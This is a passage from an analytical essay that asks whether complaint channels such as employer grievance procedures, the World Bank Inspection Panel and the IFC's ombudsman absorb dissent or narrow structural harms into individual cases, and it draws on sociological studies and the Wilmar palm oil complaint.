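In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied personnel practices at 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s threatened the legitimacy of arbitrary management. American employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. No federal employment discrimination statute explicitly required these particular structures, but so many employers adopted them that lawyers, and eventually judges, began to regard them as signs of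 compliance.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call this process legal endogeneity, because the courts took their idea of what the law required partly from the organisations that were supposed to obey it. To test the theory, *When organizations rule* analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do so when the employee lacked clout, or when the case depended on something the judges could not observe, such as the employer's motives.

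*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a later article on the same opinions, explains the method and examines who won. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how judges had treated 45 kinds of structure. They recorded deference when a judge used a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without asking whether it worked, called it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it wasn't, or relied on it while admitting it was inadequate.

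In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, the coders found no deference before 1980 but found it in almost 30 per cent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Two cases show how a grievance procedure can help an employer defend itself in court. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned a finding that a Michigan hospital had dismissed a man because of his race. One of its reasons was that he had never used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In 2000 a New York court ruled against a woman who said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's procedure required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and gave no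 guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but held that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employees were less likely to win when judges deferred to an employer's structures, such as a grievance procedure, without examining them. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43 per cent of the opinions. In the main statistical model of Krieger and colleagues, each structure that a judge deferred to cut the odds of such a victory by about two-thirds, which would reduce an even chance to about 25 per cent. If the judge instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would fall to about 23 per cent. A grievance procedure that nobody examined therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that a judge examined and found adequate.

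The figures cover all 45 kinds of structure, including staff handbooks and redundancy plans, so they don't isolate the effect of grievance procedures. They also come only from written opinions, and most discrimination charges never reach that stage. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether deference caused judges to rule for employers, or whether judges who had already decided to rule for employers cited the structures to justify their decisions.

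There are several reasons to doubt that judges were just looking for excuses. The pattern held when comparing opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. It also held for employers' requests to decide a case without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. This is good evidence against judicial bias as the explanation, but it does less to rule out the possibility that employees with weak cases also tend to put up weak challenges to an employer's procedures, giving judges little reason to examine those procedures.

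More importantly for the critics' argument, the coders recorded whether judges examined a structure, not whether it was any good, so in some of these cases the judge may have trusted a procedure that deserved it. The study cannot show how often perceived legitimacy exceeded normative legitimacy. But it does show that judges often did not check, and a judge who does not check will trust a bad grievance procedure as readily as a good one. In the New York case, the opinion itself set out the defects, but they made no difference.

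Experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013), which Krieger and colleagues describe, come closer to demonstrating a gap. Participants read about hypothetical organisations, some of which had diversity programmes or similar structures. White people and men judged the organisations with these structures to be fair to minorities and women, even when they had been given evidence that these groups had fared badly there.

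Regulators can be harder to satisfy than judges. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had published guidelines saying that a harassment procedure should let employees bypass the harasser and protect them from retaliation. The employer's procedure in the New York case did neither, but the court dismissed the guidelines as non-binding. If the judge had applied them, the company would have had to improve its procedure before using it as a defence.

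International organisations can gain even more from judges' approval because, as the New York University clinic noted, an adequate internal mechanism can help them keep their immunity from suit. If a court accepted a mechanism as adequate without examining it, the people harmed would lose their chance of a judgment and be left with only the mechanism. That lost chance counts against the channel in the formula for restraint.

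### Audiences with conflicting demands

Campaigners have urged the World Bank to write human rights into its policies, while borrowing governments want flexibility and deference to their own laws. *The World Bank, human rights, and organizational legitimacy strategies* (2019) argues that the Bank responded to these competing demands with "decoupling" in its 2016 Environmental and Social Framework, which sets rules that borrowers must follow on matters such as labour and resettlement. Decoupling is a term from organisational sociology for separating what an organisation says from what it does.

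The labour rules are one of the article's examples. The Bank described the framework as consistent with key human rights concepts. But where a country's law restricts trade unions, the rules require only that borrowers don't stop workers from making other arrangements or punish those who take part. Campaigners could quote the Bank's statements while governments that restrict unions went on borrowing. According to the article, this practice may damage the Bank's legitimacy in the long run.

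Complaints to the World Bank's Inspection Panel can expose only some of the ways in which the Bank's reputation is better than it deserves. If the Bank ignores its own labour rules, a published finding may help correct its reputation. But if the rules themselves offer less than the Bank's statements implied, workers may have a good grievance and the Bank can still truthfully reply that an independent body found no violation.

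## The charge that complaint channels absorb dissent

Workers who receive that reply may drop the matter, take it to a union or a newspaper, or protest in the street. The critics' first premise is that complaint channels make people more likely to drop it.

This charge is a claim about what people would otherwise have done, so it is as hard to test as a claim about restraint. For it to hold, the complainants must have been ready to oppose the institution in some way that would have harmed it more than a complaint, and the channel must have stopped them, rather than fear or lack of money. The harm they complained of must also remain, because people who have their land back have little reason to go on protesting. Sociologists and anthropologists have described at least six ways in which a channel might absorb dissent. The evidence for them is very uneven, and some of it does not concern complaints.

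### Giving opponents a place inside

The oldest of these accounts concerns co-optation. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick defined it as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to it. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in the American South. The TVA promised to work through local institutions, and it handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the wealthier farmers and their lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation.

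Selznick called co-optation formal when an organisation shares only the appearance of authority or its routine work, and informal when it shares actual power. He saw both at the TVA. Local farmers' associations helped run the fertiliser programme but had little say in policy. The colleges, by contrast, drew the agency into their quarrels with other federal bodies that did more for poor farmers, and got it to give up plans for wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

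Co-optation absorbs dissent only if opponents who accept a place inside an institution soften their demands while the institution carries on as before. The farmers' associations come close to this, though it is not clear that their members had ever been opponents. The colleges did change the agency's decisions, so they restrained it according to the formula for restraint, but for the benefit of people who already had influence. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, emphasises New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination", which leaves less for co-optation to explain.

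A complaint office seldom gives its users a position like the colleges'. A villager who complains to the World Bank's Inspection Panel may get an investigation but gets no say in running the Bank.

An institution can instead offer places to campaign groups. Felix Anderl (2022), in *Broken Solidarities*, argues that the World Bank weakened the movement against it by opening up. Some activists gained access and their criticism softened, while the wider movement fragmented. *Complex Rule in Global Governance*, an article that makes the same argument, describes how a mass transnational movement peaked in the 1990s and then shrank into a small professional network that now takes part in the Bank's operations. On this view, the movement could have split without anyone at the Bank planning it.

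If the argument is right, activists should moderate their demands after they gain access, and those left outside should lose strength as a result. The article reports that activists lament their fragmentation and cannot organise another mass movement, although they despise the Bank as much as ever. This fits absorption well, but mass movements usually fade sooner or later, including those against institutions that never gave activists access.

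Anderl's cases are also consultations rather than complaint channels. They are the Extractive Industries Review, which examined the Bank's support for oil, gas and mining, and the Civil Society Policy Forum, where campaigners meet Bank staff. The Panel may have contributed to the split, since helping villagers with complaints is work for professionals, but his cases are not evidence that it did.

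### Calming people one at a time

Other accounts concern individuals. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) compared complaint departments to the last stage of a confidence trick. After swindlers have taken a victim's money, one of them may stay behind to console the victim, or "mark", so that he does not go to the police. Goffman thought respectable organisations had even more reason to console people, because a restaurant or department store cannot leave town as swindlers can.

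In his account, restaurant hostesses and grievance committees listen with apparent sympathy until the complainant calms down. Managers know that a complaint is likely to lose force once someone has fully expressed it. They can also stall, which gives people time to get used to a loss, or offer consolations such as a second chance, a lesser position or money. Those who do this work protect themselves from guilt by treating complaints as "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury".

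If Goffman is right, people who complain and get nothing should be less angry afterwards and less likely to take the matter further. His essay gives many examples but no measurements. The 1990 experiment on voice offers some support, since even a hearing held too late to affect the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But the experiment did not test whether speaking made anyone less willing to protest. Goffman was also writing mainly about humiliation. Sympathy may help a swindled man give up the idea that he is shrewd, but it does not replace a farmer's lost field.

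Goffman also counted formal complaint as a way of refusing consolation. A customer whom the floor staff cannot soothe demands to see the manager, and an association that defends a minority may prefer bringing a test case to having the victim pacified. So complaining can quiet people or help them fight, depending largely on whether the person who hears the complaint has to act on it.

Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes a grievance procedure that works without consoling anyone. Burawoy, a sociologist, spent ten months in the mid-1970s as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked thirty years earlier. Burawoy found less conflict between workers and managers than Roy had, and more among the workers.

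He gave three reasons. Workers had turned piecework into an absorbing game, they could move to better jobs within the firm, and they had what he called an "internal state", made up of collective bargaining and the grievance procedure. The procedure treated each worker as a kind of citizen with rights and duties under the contract. A worker could win a dispute over the contract, but in doing so he accepted management's right to run the plant, much as Luhmann's litigants strengthen the authority of the court.

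Burawoy compares one plant at two dates, which is a better comparison than most writers on absorption have. But the plant changed owners between those dates, and the piecework game and the better jobs might explain the calm without the grievance procedure. A stronger test would compare similar plants with and without a grievance procedure and count the strikes and slowdowns in each. The procedure Burawoy studied also had a union behind it, which most complaint channels do not.

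The anthropologist Laura Nader wrote about pressure to settle in *Harmony Ideology* (1990), which draws on her fieldwork in Talea, a Zapotec village in southern Mexico whose courts strongly favoured compromise. She thought a similar ideal had spread in the United States from the 1970s, when reformers promoted mediation as an alternative to lawsuits. Mediators ask how the parties can agree, so a dispute can end without anyone deciding who did wrong, as can happen when complainants to the Inspection Panel accept mediation.

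Harmony absorbs dissent only if people with good claims are pressured into settling for less than they could have won. Nader recorded what happened in the village courts and what American reformers said, but we can't learn from either how much particular claimants gave up. Talea also fits the critics' argument poorly, because Nader concluded that the villagers cultivated harmony partly to keep the Mexican state out of their affairs, so in their case it helped the weaker side.

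Some complainants prefer a quiet resolution to a formal ruling. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*, by the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2020), describes an independent office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that handled harassment and related complaints. In the 1980s more than 90 per cent of the people who used it wanted an informal, confidential process. Three-quarters said they did not want their harassers punished and just wanted the problem to stop. They also feared that a formal complaint would bring reprisals or rejection, so it is hard to tell how much of their preference for an informal process came from that fear.

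### Wearing people down

In *Complaint!* (2021), the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed collected testimony from students and staff who had complained about harassment, bullying and discrimination at universities, mainly in Britain. They described unanswered letters, missing files and procedures that dragged on until they were too tired or ill to continue. Ahmed calls this "strategic inefficiency", because a university can benefit from handling complaints badly.

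Whether or not anybody intends it, exhaustion absorbs dissent if people abandon a complaint while the harm continues and are too worn out to oppose the institution in other ways. The testimonies Ahmed collected are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often, because people whose universities settled their complaints quickly had little reason to talk to her.

Taekyoon Kim (2010), in *Global Accountability in Flux*, makes a similar charge against the World Bank. He argues that the Bank deliberately designed its system to reduce the number of requests for accountability, and he calls the result "phased denial". If he is right, however, the Bank is mostly keeping people out of its procedure, so the procedure cannot absorb their dissent.

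The Inspection Panel receives so few requests that it is unlikely to be drawing many villagers away from protest directly, which is a serious problem for the claim that it absorbs protest on a large scale. If it weakens opposition to the Bank as a whole, it probably does so through the campaign groups that Anderl studied, or through distant sympathisers who assume that somebody is already looking into the matter.

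### Harassment procedures in American firms

According to Dobbin and Kalev, lawyers first devised grievance procedures for sexual harassment in American companies "to intercept victims who were planning to sue". This was plainly an attempt to absorb dissent. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers another reason to have these procedures by ruling that a grievance procedure and training could protect companies from some harassment suits.

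In an earlier study, *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), the same two sociologists asked whether the procedures had helped women. They surveyed 805 private employers about when each had adopted its policies, and matched the answers to an annual federal census of each workplace's staff by sex, race and occupational category. The data ran from 1971 to 2002, by which time 98 per cent of the employers had a procedure.

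Harassment is hard to measure, partly because a new procedure may reveal more of it. Dobbin and Kalev therefore looked at women's share of management jobs. Women often quit after harassment, so a procedure that reduced it should help a firm keep its women managers. Dobbin and Kalev compared each workplace before and after it adopted a procedure, controlling for the firm's other personnel policies, the make-up of the workforce, and trends in the firm's state and industry.

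Across all the workplaces, grievance procedures led to no statistically significant gain for any group of women, and the share of Asian-American women in management fell. The results were worse where men held almost all the management jobs. The table shows the quarter of the sample with the fewest women managers, where women held less than 6.7 per cent of these jobs.

| Group | Change in share of management jobs after a grievance procedure |
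|---|---|
| Black women | 14% fall |
| Latina women | 10% fall |
| Asian-American women | 10% fall |
| White women | No significant change |

These are proportional falls from a low base. If Black women held 10 of every 1,000 management jobs, a 14 per cent fall would leave them with between 8 and 9. The losses were smaller in workplaces with more women managers, and the share of managers who were Latina rose in the quarter of sampled workplaces with the most women managers.

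Dobbin and Kalev blame retaliation. They cite a survey of federal workers in which two-thirds of the women who had reported harassers suffered reprisals, such as taunts, demotion or dismissal. Dobbin gives a lower figure, retaliation in half of all complaints, in a summary that covers discrimination as well as harassment. He adds that workers who complain of harassment end up with worse careers and health than workers who suffer similar harassment and keep quiet. Retaliation would also help explain why the losses depended on who ran the workplace, since women are more likely than men to believe a complaint.

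The 2019 study did not measure retaliation itself, however. Women might have left anyway if some firms adopted procedures because harassment was already getting worse, but another of the study's results makes this less likely. Women's share of management rose after firms introduced harassment training for managers, and firms with a growing problem would have had just as much reason to introduce training.

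A later article, *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, is less critical. It concludes that investing more in the procedures is unlikely to have much effect on discrimination, but it also cites research in which most US postal workers were satisfied with their grievance procedure.

If Dobbin and Kalev are right, Goffman's account of consolation does not fit these firms. A woman who complains, suffers reprisals and resigns has not been consoled, but her employer is rid of an opponent without having to repair the harm. Confidentiality rules also help the employer, because women who have complained about the same man may never hear of each other. However, the study does not show how many of these women would have sued or organised if their employer had offered no procedure. Employers can also retaliate against people who protest openly.

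### Complaints that feed a campaign

Secrecy doesn't always hold. In 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left Uber, published an account of what happened when she reported her manager for propositioning her. The personnel department told her that it was his first offence, but she later met other women who had reported the same man. After the article appeared, Uber hired Eric Holder, a former attorney general, to investigate, and set up an independent complaints office on his advice, as Dobbin and Kalev recount. Because she had complained, Fowler could write about the company's conduct as well as her manager's.

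A complaint channel can give campaigners advantages they would struggle to get themselves. It obliges the institution to write down its version of events, its deadlines give journalists a reason to return to the subject, and an official finding is harder to dismiss than a leaflet. A channel can also introduce complainants to one another. Some online systems let a victim record a report of harassment and hold it back until somebody else complains about the same person. Ahmed's book contains much evidence of exhaustion, but it also includes a chapter by former students who had complained together and continued to act as a group.

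Campaigners have combined complaints to the Inspection Panel with protest. In 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet asked the Panel to examine a Bank-backed plan to move about 58,000 farmers to a part of China's Qinghai province where Tibetan and Mongol herders lived. The group's supporters went on protesting and lobbying governments while the case was open. The Panel found serious breaches of the Bank's policies, and in 2000 China gave up the Bank's money and said it would pay for the resettlement itself. The complaint and the protests reinforced each other, although they stopped the Bank's part in the plan and not necessarily the plan itself. Kim, who examined the Panel's China case along with one from Argentina, warns that too much emphasis on accountability can stop the Bank from doing its job, which is almost the reverse of the charge that complaints are harmless.

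Critics react in varied ways when institutions open up to them, which suggests that absorption isn't automatic. *Keeping Your Enemies Close?* (Anderl, Daphi and Deitelhoff, 2021) examines how parts of the Global Justice Movement in Europe and Southeast Asia reacted when international organisations did this. Some groups cooperated closely, some cooperated for a limited time, and some refused. Others worked with certain organisations while strongly opposing the rest. Their choices depended partly on whether they thought an organisation was sincere, and they could change their minds after dealing with it.

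In *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, Kathryn Sikkink describes activists who can get a hearing both at home and abroad. They tend to concentrate on domestic politics but keep international pressure in reserve. Villagers who are mainly fighting their own government could keep a complaint to a foreign lender in reserve in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that access increases activity. Hanegraaff and Poletti (2017), in *The stakeholder model paradox*, used data on more than 8,000 organisations active at United Nations climate conferences and World Trade Organization meetings. They found that, among groups representing global interests, greater openness encouraged civic groups more than business groups. However, a group that sends delegates to a conference may have stopped marching outside it, and their data would cover only the delegates. They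 also studied access to meetings, which is quite different from a right to complain.

Complaints may even depend on organised opposition. *Accountability or Appeasement?* (Crooks and Stedman 2025), a Stanford thesis on the Inspection Panel, found that the involvement of civil society organisations influenced how far a complaint progressed, though Bank management had the greatest influence. If complaints do depend on organised opposition, campaigners who let the campaign lapse to concentrate on the complaint may weaken the complaint as well.

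### Protest that stops because the harm has stopped

A movement may also shrink because it is getting what it wanted. Suppose a dam harms 100 families, and 60 of them would join a blockade if there were no complaint channel. With the channel, only 30 join. If 18 of the 30 families who would otherwise have joined stopped protesting because good replacement land ended the harm to them, the channel can have absorbed at most 12 families, not all 30 as a critic might conclude.

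A headcount can also understate how many families the channel absorbed. Perhaps 10 of the 30 families at the blockade would have stayed at home if they had not met the organisers through the complaint. Then only 20 of the original 60 are there, and 40 are missing. Subtracting the 18 with new land leaves up to 22 whom the channel may have absorbed. The headcount is still 30 because the channel also brought in 10 newcomers.

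Payments are even harder to count. Goffman included compensation among the ways to console people, but a payment that covers the whole loss repairs the harm. A family that accepts $500 for a field worth $5,000, because it cannot afford to wait, recovers only a tenth of its loss. If the family then leaves the blockade, the institution has bought off most of the family's grievance very cheaply.

Even fully compensating some families can weaken those still waiting. The families with the clearest claims may also be the ones confident enough to lead a blockade, so if the bank compensates them first, it can leave the others without leaders. The 18 families with new land were not cheated, and it would be wrong to wish they had stayed poor for the sake of the campaign. But the remaining families are less able to press their own claims, which is close to the split that Anderl describes.

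### The missing comparison

Few studies compare how much people protest with and without a complaint channel, so nobody knows how much protest such channels absorb, or whether they create more than they absorb. Interviewing complainants isn't enough, because people are poor judges of what they would have done if they had never complained. Comparing protest counts at institutions with and without channels isn't enough either, since institutions often adopt channels in response to protest.

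A change in the Inspection Panel's rules might allow a fairer test. For projects approved before September 2020, people could complain only until the loan closed or the Bank had paid out 95 per cent of it, while later projects allow fifteen months more. A researcher could compare protests and lawsuits during those fifteen months at projects approved shortly before and shortly after the change. If the Panel absorbs dissent, the later projects should have fewer protests and lawsuits, even where nobody has repaired the harm. But the pandemic disrupted projects on both sides of the date, and so few villagers know about the Panel that the difference might be too small to detect.

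## The charge that they turn structural harms into individual cases

The critics' second premise is that complaint channels turn structural harms into individual cases. Even if people keep protesting after they complain, their complaint may have turned into something else by the time anybody rules on it. This change is easier to study than absorption, because researchers can compare what people complained about with what the office investigated.

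### A land deal in four steps

Suppose a government leases 2,000 hectares of common land to a sugar company, and a development bank lends the company the money to plant it. Sixty families nearby have grazed cattle there for generations. They don't think anybody has the right to lease the land, and they don't want to become labourers on a sugar estate. They complain to the bank.

Under its rules on standing, the bank's complaint office hears only people who can show that the project harmed them. Twelve families lost fruit trees and have photographs of the trees. The other forty-eight lost only shared grazing, which no document records, so the complaint goes ahead in the names of the twelve.

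To be admissible, the complaint must also identify a rule that the bank broke. No rule forbids lending to companies that lease common land, but one does require fair compensation, and the company's valuer ignored the age of the fruit trees. The office therefore admits a complaint about the price of the trees.

The remedy follows from the breach. The office finds that the company owes each family another $400, and the company pays $4,800 in all.

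Twelve families are better off, and everyone at the office has done their job properly. The bank may also value fruit trees more carefully when it finances the next sugar estate. But nobody has considered whether the bank should help turn common grazing into sugar estates, because the office has no power to rule on the bank's aims.

This narrowing has a good defence. An investigator needs a standard to judge by, and the bank's rules provide one. If the office could decide whether sugar estates are good for a country, a few appointed officials would be making development policy, perhaps against the wishes of an elected government. Courts narrow disputes too. So critics have to show that the procedure filters out serious harms that nobody else will deal with, not just that it narrows complaints.

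### Victims, perpetrators and complaint handlers

Much of the theory comes from American writing on discrimination. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978), the legal scholar Alan Freeman contrasted the victim's view of discrimination with the perpetrator's. For the victim, discrimination consists of conditions such as bad housing and lack of work, and lasts until they change. The perpetrator's view reduces it to wrongful acts by particular people, so it ends when they stop. Freeman argued that the Supreme Court had largely adopted the perpetrator's view, which lets everyone not at fault feel innocent. On that view, the valuer in the land deal is at fault but the directors who approved the loan are not.

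Some people give up before a procedure can narrow their complaint. For *The Civil Rights Society* (1988), the political scientist Kristin Bumiller interviewed people who believed they had suffered discrimination but had not taken legal action. They were reluctant to see themselves as victims because it felt like admitting defeat and losing control of their lives. Many preferred to endure the treatment. She interviewed only a small group, and this reluctance may be weaker when a village complains together. Still, a law that relies on victims to come forward will miss people like those she interviewed.

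The legal scholar Richard Abel extended the criticism to mediation and other alternatives to the courts. In his contribution to *The Politics of Informal Justice* (1982), he argued that these alternatives handle grievances one at a time and so discourage people with the same opponent from acting together. Lawsuits often do the same, so his argument is stronger where tenants might otherwise have formed a union than where each would have sued the landlord separately.

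*Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), by Lauren Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande, draws on interviews with employers' internal complaint handlers. The handlers tended to see civil rights law as a general demand for fairness, much like good management. They often recast allegations of discrimination as cases of poor management or personal conflict, and looked for solutions that would let people work together again.

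Treating a complaint of discrimination as a personality clash or a case of bad management can help an employee who was treated badly but would lose in court. However, if five women complain about the same supervisor and the handler sees five personality clashes, the employer's records will contain no sign of discrimination. The interviews with handlers are good evidence of how they think, but cannot show how often they were wrong, because some complaints of discrimination really are about bad managers.

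### Immanent and contestational complaints

Balaton-Chrimes and Haines (2015) apply a similar argument to the development banks in *The Depoliticisation of Accountability Processes for Land-Based Grievances, and the IFC CAO*. They distinguish "immanent" complaints about how a project is carried out, such as that of the families who want a better price for their trees, from "contestational" complaints, which reject central parts of the lender's model of development. The families who think nobody should turn common land into something to buy and sell have a contestational complaint.

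In their view, a bank's complaint office can at best provide relief for immanent complaints. Because the office is part of the bank and shares its basic values, it is poorly placed to deal with people who reject those values. Worse, it may make the bank's failure to answer those people look legitimate. Their example is a complaint to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) about Wilmar, a palm oil company with plantations in Indonesia. The case is a good test of their claim, partly because CAO published so much about it.

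### The complaint against Wilmar

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in companies for the World Bank Group, backed Wilmar four times between 2003 and 2008. It supported the company's trade in crude palm oil twice, and it approved loans of $62.5 million to build and then expand a refinery in Ukraine that used Indonesian oil.

In July 2007 nineteen signatories, led by the campaign group Forest Peoples Programme and two Indonesian organisations, complained to CAO. They accused Wilmar's companies of clearing forest illegally, seizing indigenous peoples' customary land and failing to set up agreed smallholdings. They also accused IFC of breaking its own rules by classing the investments as low-risk. CAO divided the complaint into three topics. Its investigators took on IFC's conduct and, later, Wilmar's compliance with Indonesian law, while its mediators worked on the disputes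 between Wilmar and the villagers.

The mediation achieved a great deal for the people who took part. In late 2008 Wilmar's subsidiaries reached agreements with more than 1,000 members of two communities in West Kalimantan over 3,170 hectares of land. The companies agreed to return 1,699 hectares of community forest, compensate households and support smallholder plantations, according to CAO's closing report, *Indonesia* (2014). Carrying out the agreements took until 2013. One of the last items was 215 million rupiah paid in place of replanting 47 hectares of forest, and the villagers put some of the money towards a mosque.

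Critics could accept all of this and still say that the mediation left IFC's lending policy alone. The investigation is more difficult for them.

IFC sorted projects into Category A for significant harm, B for limited harm and C for minimal harm or none, and gave Category C projects far less scrutiny. CAO (2009) found in its audit that IFC's environmental staff initially put the first Wilmar trade investment in Category B, but the investment department wanted C and prevailed. For the refinery, the environmental staff proposed Category A and a full assessment of the Indonesian supply chain. IFC chose B and left out the supply chain, partly because, it said, nobody could trace the oil to particular plantations. Wilmar had disclosed in its own annual report that an independent party could trace it.

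The complaint was about particular plantations, but CAO traced these decisions to structural problems at IFC. It found that IFC had known about the industry's problems for more than twenty years but had no strategy for dealing with them, so "deal making prevailed". It blamed commercial pressure rather than carelessness, and warned that the gap in scrutiny gave people inside and outside IFC a reason to push for Category C. It also concluded that IFC's narrow view of its investments was inconsistent with its mandate to reduce poverty.

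### What the audit changed

At first IFC seemed determined to keep investing. In August 2009 it argued that palm oil had "considerable potential for job creation and economic growth", according to Bretton Woods Project's *Breaking the chains* (2009). On 14 August the campaigners' letter, Forest Peoples Programme's *IFC Compliance Failures in Oil Pam Sector* (2009), demanded effective action from the Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, and IFC's board. Two weeks later Zoellick (2009) replied that IFC would approve no new palm oil investments until it had a strategy.

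In November, after campaigners asked about the rest of the World Bank Group, Zoellick extended the suspension to its public-sector lending, according to CAO's *Audit Monitoring Report* (2010). The Group adopted a strategy on 31 March 2011, and IFC (2011) announced the end of the nineteen-month suspension the next day.

The suspension covered only new investments. In January 2010 IFC paid out $47.5 million on the refinery loans it had already approved. CAO's *Compliance Investigation* (2016) found that IFC did so without making sure that the borrower had met the environmental and social conditions.

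Other changes lasted longer. IFC rewrote its procedure so that the category of a trade investment would reflect the risks of the whole company, including any plantations it owned. Zoellick also required senior managers to review any proposed project involving a company with an active CAO case. Under the new strategy, staff had to assess a country's land rights and governance before investing in palm oil there. Forest Peoples Programme, the lead complainant, said the case had clarified that IFC's standards applied to the full supply chain for every commodity. In *The World Bank's palm oil policy* (2013), it reported that IFC's investments in large palm oil companies had "virtually stopped".

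The palm oil industry's supporters also seem to have expected the new safeguards to matter. An industry lobby group attacked them in 2011, according to Mongabay's *Palm oil lobby attacks World Bank's new social and environmental safeguards* (2011). CAO's *Compliance Monitoring Report* (2018) records that IFC processed no new palm oil investments between April 2016 and May 2018.

Campaigners deserve some of the credit for the pause. CAO could not order a suspension, and the World Bank Group (2011) attributed the pause both to the audit and to concerns raised by civil society organisations. In a presentation on the strategy, Andrew Hamilton explained that outside criticism had weakened IFC's "license to operate". But the audit probably made a large difference. It revealed that the investment department had twice overruled the environmental staff, which outsiders could hardly have found out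 on their own. Zoellick also reversed a position that IFC had just defended, and such a reversal is among the better kinds of evidence that a grievance mechanism restrained someone.

### Whether the change was structural

The new procedures changed rules that apply to companies other than Wilmar, including rules that had given staff a reason to overlook harm. That is a structural change, so the second premise is false if it means that complaint channels can never affect an institution's rules.

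The Bank's new strategy reaffirmed palm oil as a source of jobs and income for the poor, and said better planning and standards could reduce its environmental and social problems. The World Resources Institute's *The World Bank Group, Palm Oil, and Poverty* (2011) had argued, more fundamentally, that the Group should aim to reduce poverty and measure its success in doing so, rather than aim for palm oil investments. The suspension therefore gave people a chance to question the Bank's aims, but they did so in a consultation after the audit, not through the complaint itself.

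The Bank also resisted the most damaging parts of the audit. Zoellick denied that staff had committed "systematic policy violations". By April 2010, CAO had closed only one of the audit's ten conclusions, the one on trade finance procedure. IFC had not explicitly acknowledged the finding that it had acted inconsistently with its mandate. CAO closed the whole audit in 2013, when it judged that IFC had taken "a substantial approach" to the conclusions, according to CAO's *Indonesia* page on the case.

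The new rules also had gaps. IFC focused on reaching the industry through banks and other intermediaries, and Forest Peoples Programme complained that nobody had explained how the strategy would apply to these intermediaries. The Group also backed away from extending its approach to other crops, although they posed similar risks to people's land. More recently, IFC has considered returning to palm oil with a syndicated loan of up to $350 million for plantations in Gabon, according to Orishas Finance's *Retour au financement de l'huile de palme au Gabon*. By its own account, the Bank is a small investor in palm oil, so a plantation company that it turns away can often borrow elsewhere.

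The record supports a narrower version of the premise. The procedure could deal with objections to IFC's rules and practices, including some deep ones, but it could not decide whether IFC should finance palm oil at all. Balaton-Chrimes and Haines argue something close to this, but their category of immanent complaints includes much that most people would call structural. CAO could even use IFC's stated aim of reducing poverty to criticise IFC's practices, although it could not question the aim itself.

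It is also unclear how many of the complainants had a contestational grievance. They objected that Wilmar had not set up agreed smallholdings, so some of them presumably wanted a share of the palm oil business rather than an end to it. *Wilmar* (Balaton-Chrimes and Macdonald 2016) describes most of the complaints against the company as efforts to protect local people's land rights, which is compatible with either aim. People who rejected plantations altogether may also have kept quiet because CAO had no rule against plantations. If so, the procedure had narrowed their complaint before they filed it, and only interviews at the time could have shown that.

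### The families in Jambi

New rules do little for people who have already lost their land. Several indigenous communities in Jambi, Sumatra, had a long dispute with PT Asiatic Persada, a plantation company that Wilmar bought in 2006. They took part in a second complaint to CAO in 2008, which left about 3,500 hectares in dispute, according to CAO's *Indonesia* page on that case. In 2011 a violent confrontation with company staff and security forces ended in the demolition of people's homes, and the communities complained again.

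Mediation began in March 2012 and went fairly well for some groups. The company agreed to compensate 83 evicted families. It also accepted that it had never paid the Pinang Tinggi community for 258 hectares, which it promised to return and then rent back. But in April 2013, before the parties reached a final settlement, Wilmar sold the company. Mongabay (2013) reported that one of the buyers belonged to a business group owned by the brother of Wilmar's founder. The new owners had no contract with IFC, and in September they withdrew from the mediation. That December the Pinang Tinggi were evicted from their land, as CAO's *Dispute Resolution Conclusion Report* recounts.

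CAO questioned the ethics of selling the company during a mediation with no plan for the communities, but its investigators found no compliance issue with the sale. IFC's policies did not require a client to consult anyone before selling, so the complainants' grievance about the sale was serious but involved no breach of policy. They asked IFC about adding such a requirement to its contracts or policies, and reported that they received no reply after CAO published its findings in 2016. By 2018 IFC had reported no action on the findings about their case, on the grounds that it no longer had a relationship with the company.

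In Jambi, IFC changed its rules on palm oil, while the people who complained lost their homes. This is almost the opposite of what the critics expect, which is that an institution will settle individual cases so that it can leave its rules alone. The complainants still recognised the strategy and the new screening tool as key achievements of the CAO process.

### Ways to widen a complaint

The simplest way for reformers to help a complaint channel deal with structural harm is to let people complain together, as the World Bank's Inspection Panel already requires. A joint complaint can reveal a pattern that no single family could prove. Conflicts in the Indonesian palm oil industry clearly formed a pattern. POCAJI's *Promised Prosperity* documents 150 of them between rural communities and companies in four provinces.

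But an office can split up a single complaint. CAO divided the first Wilmar complaint by topic, and in Jambi it mediated separately with five community groups. It had practical reasons, since the groups had different claims and some were in conflict with one another. Separate talks may still have made it harder for the groups to bargain together.

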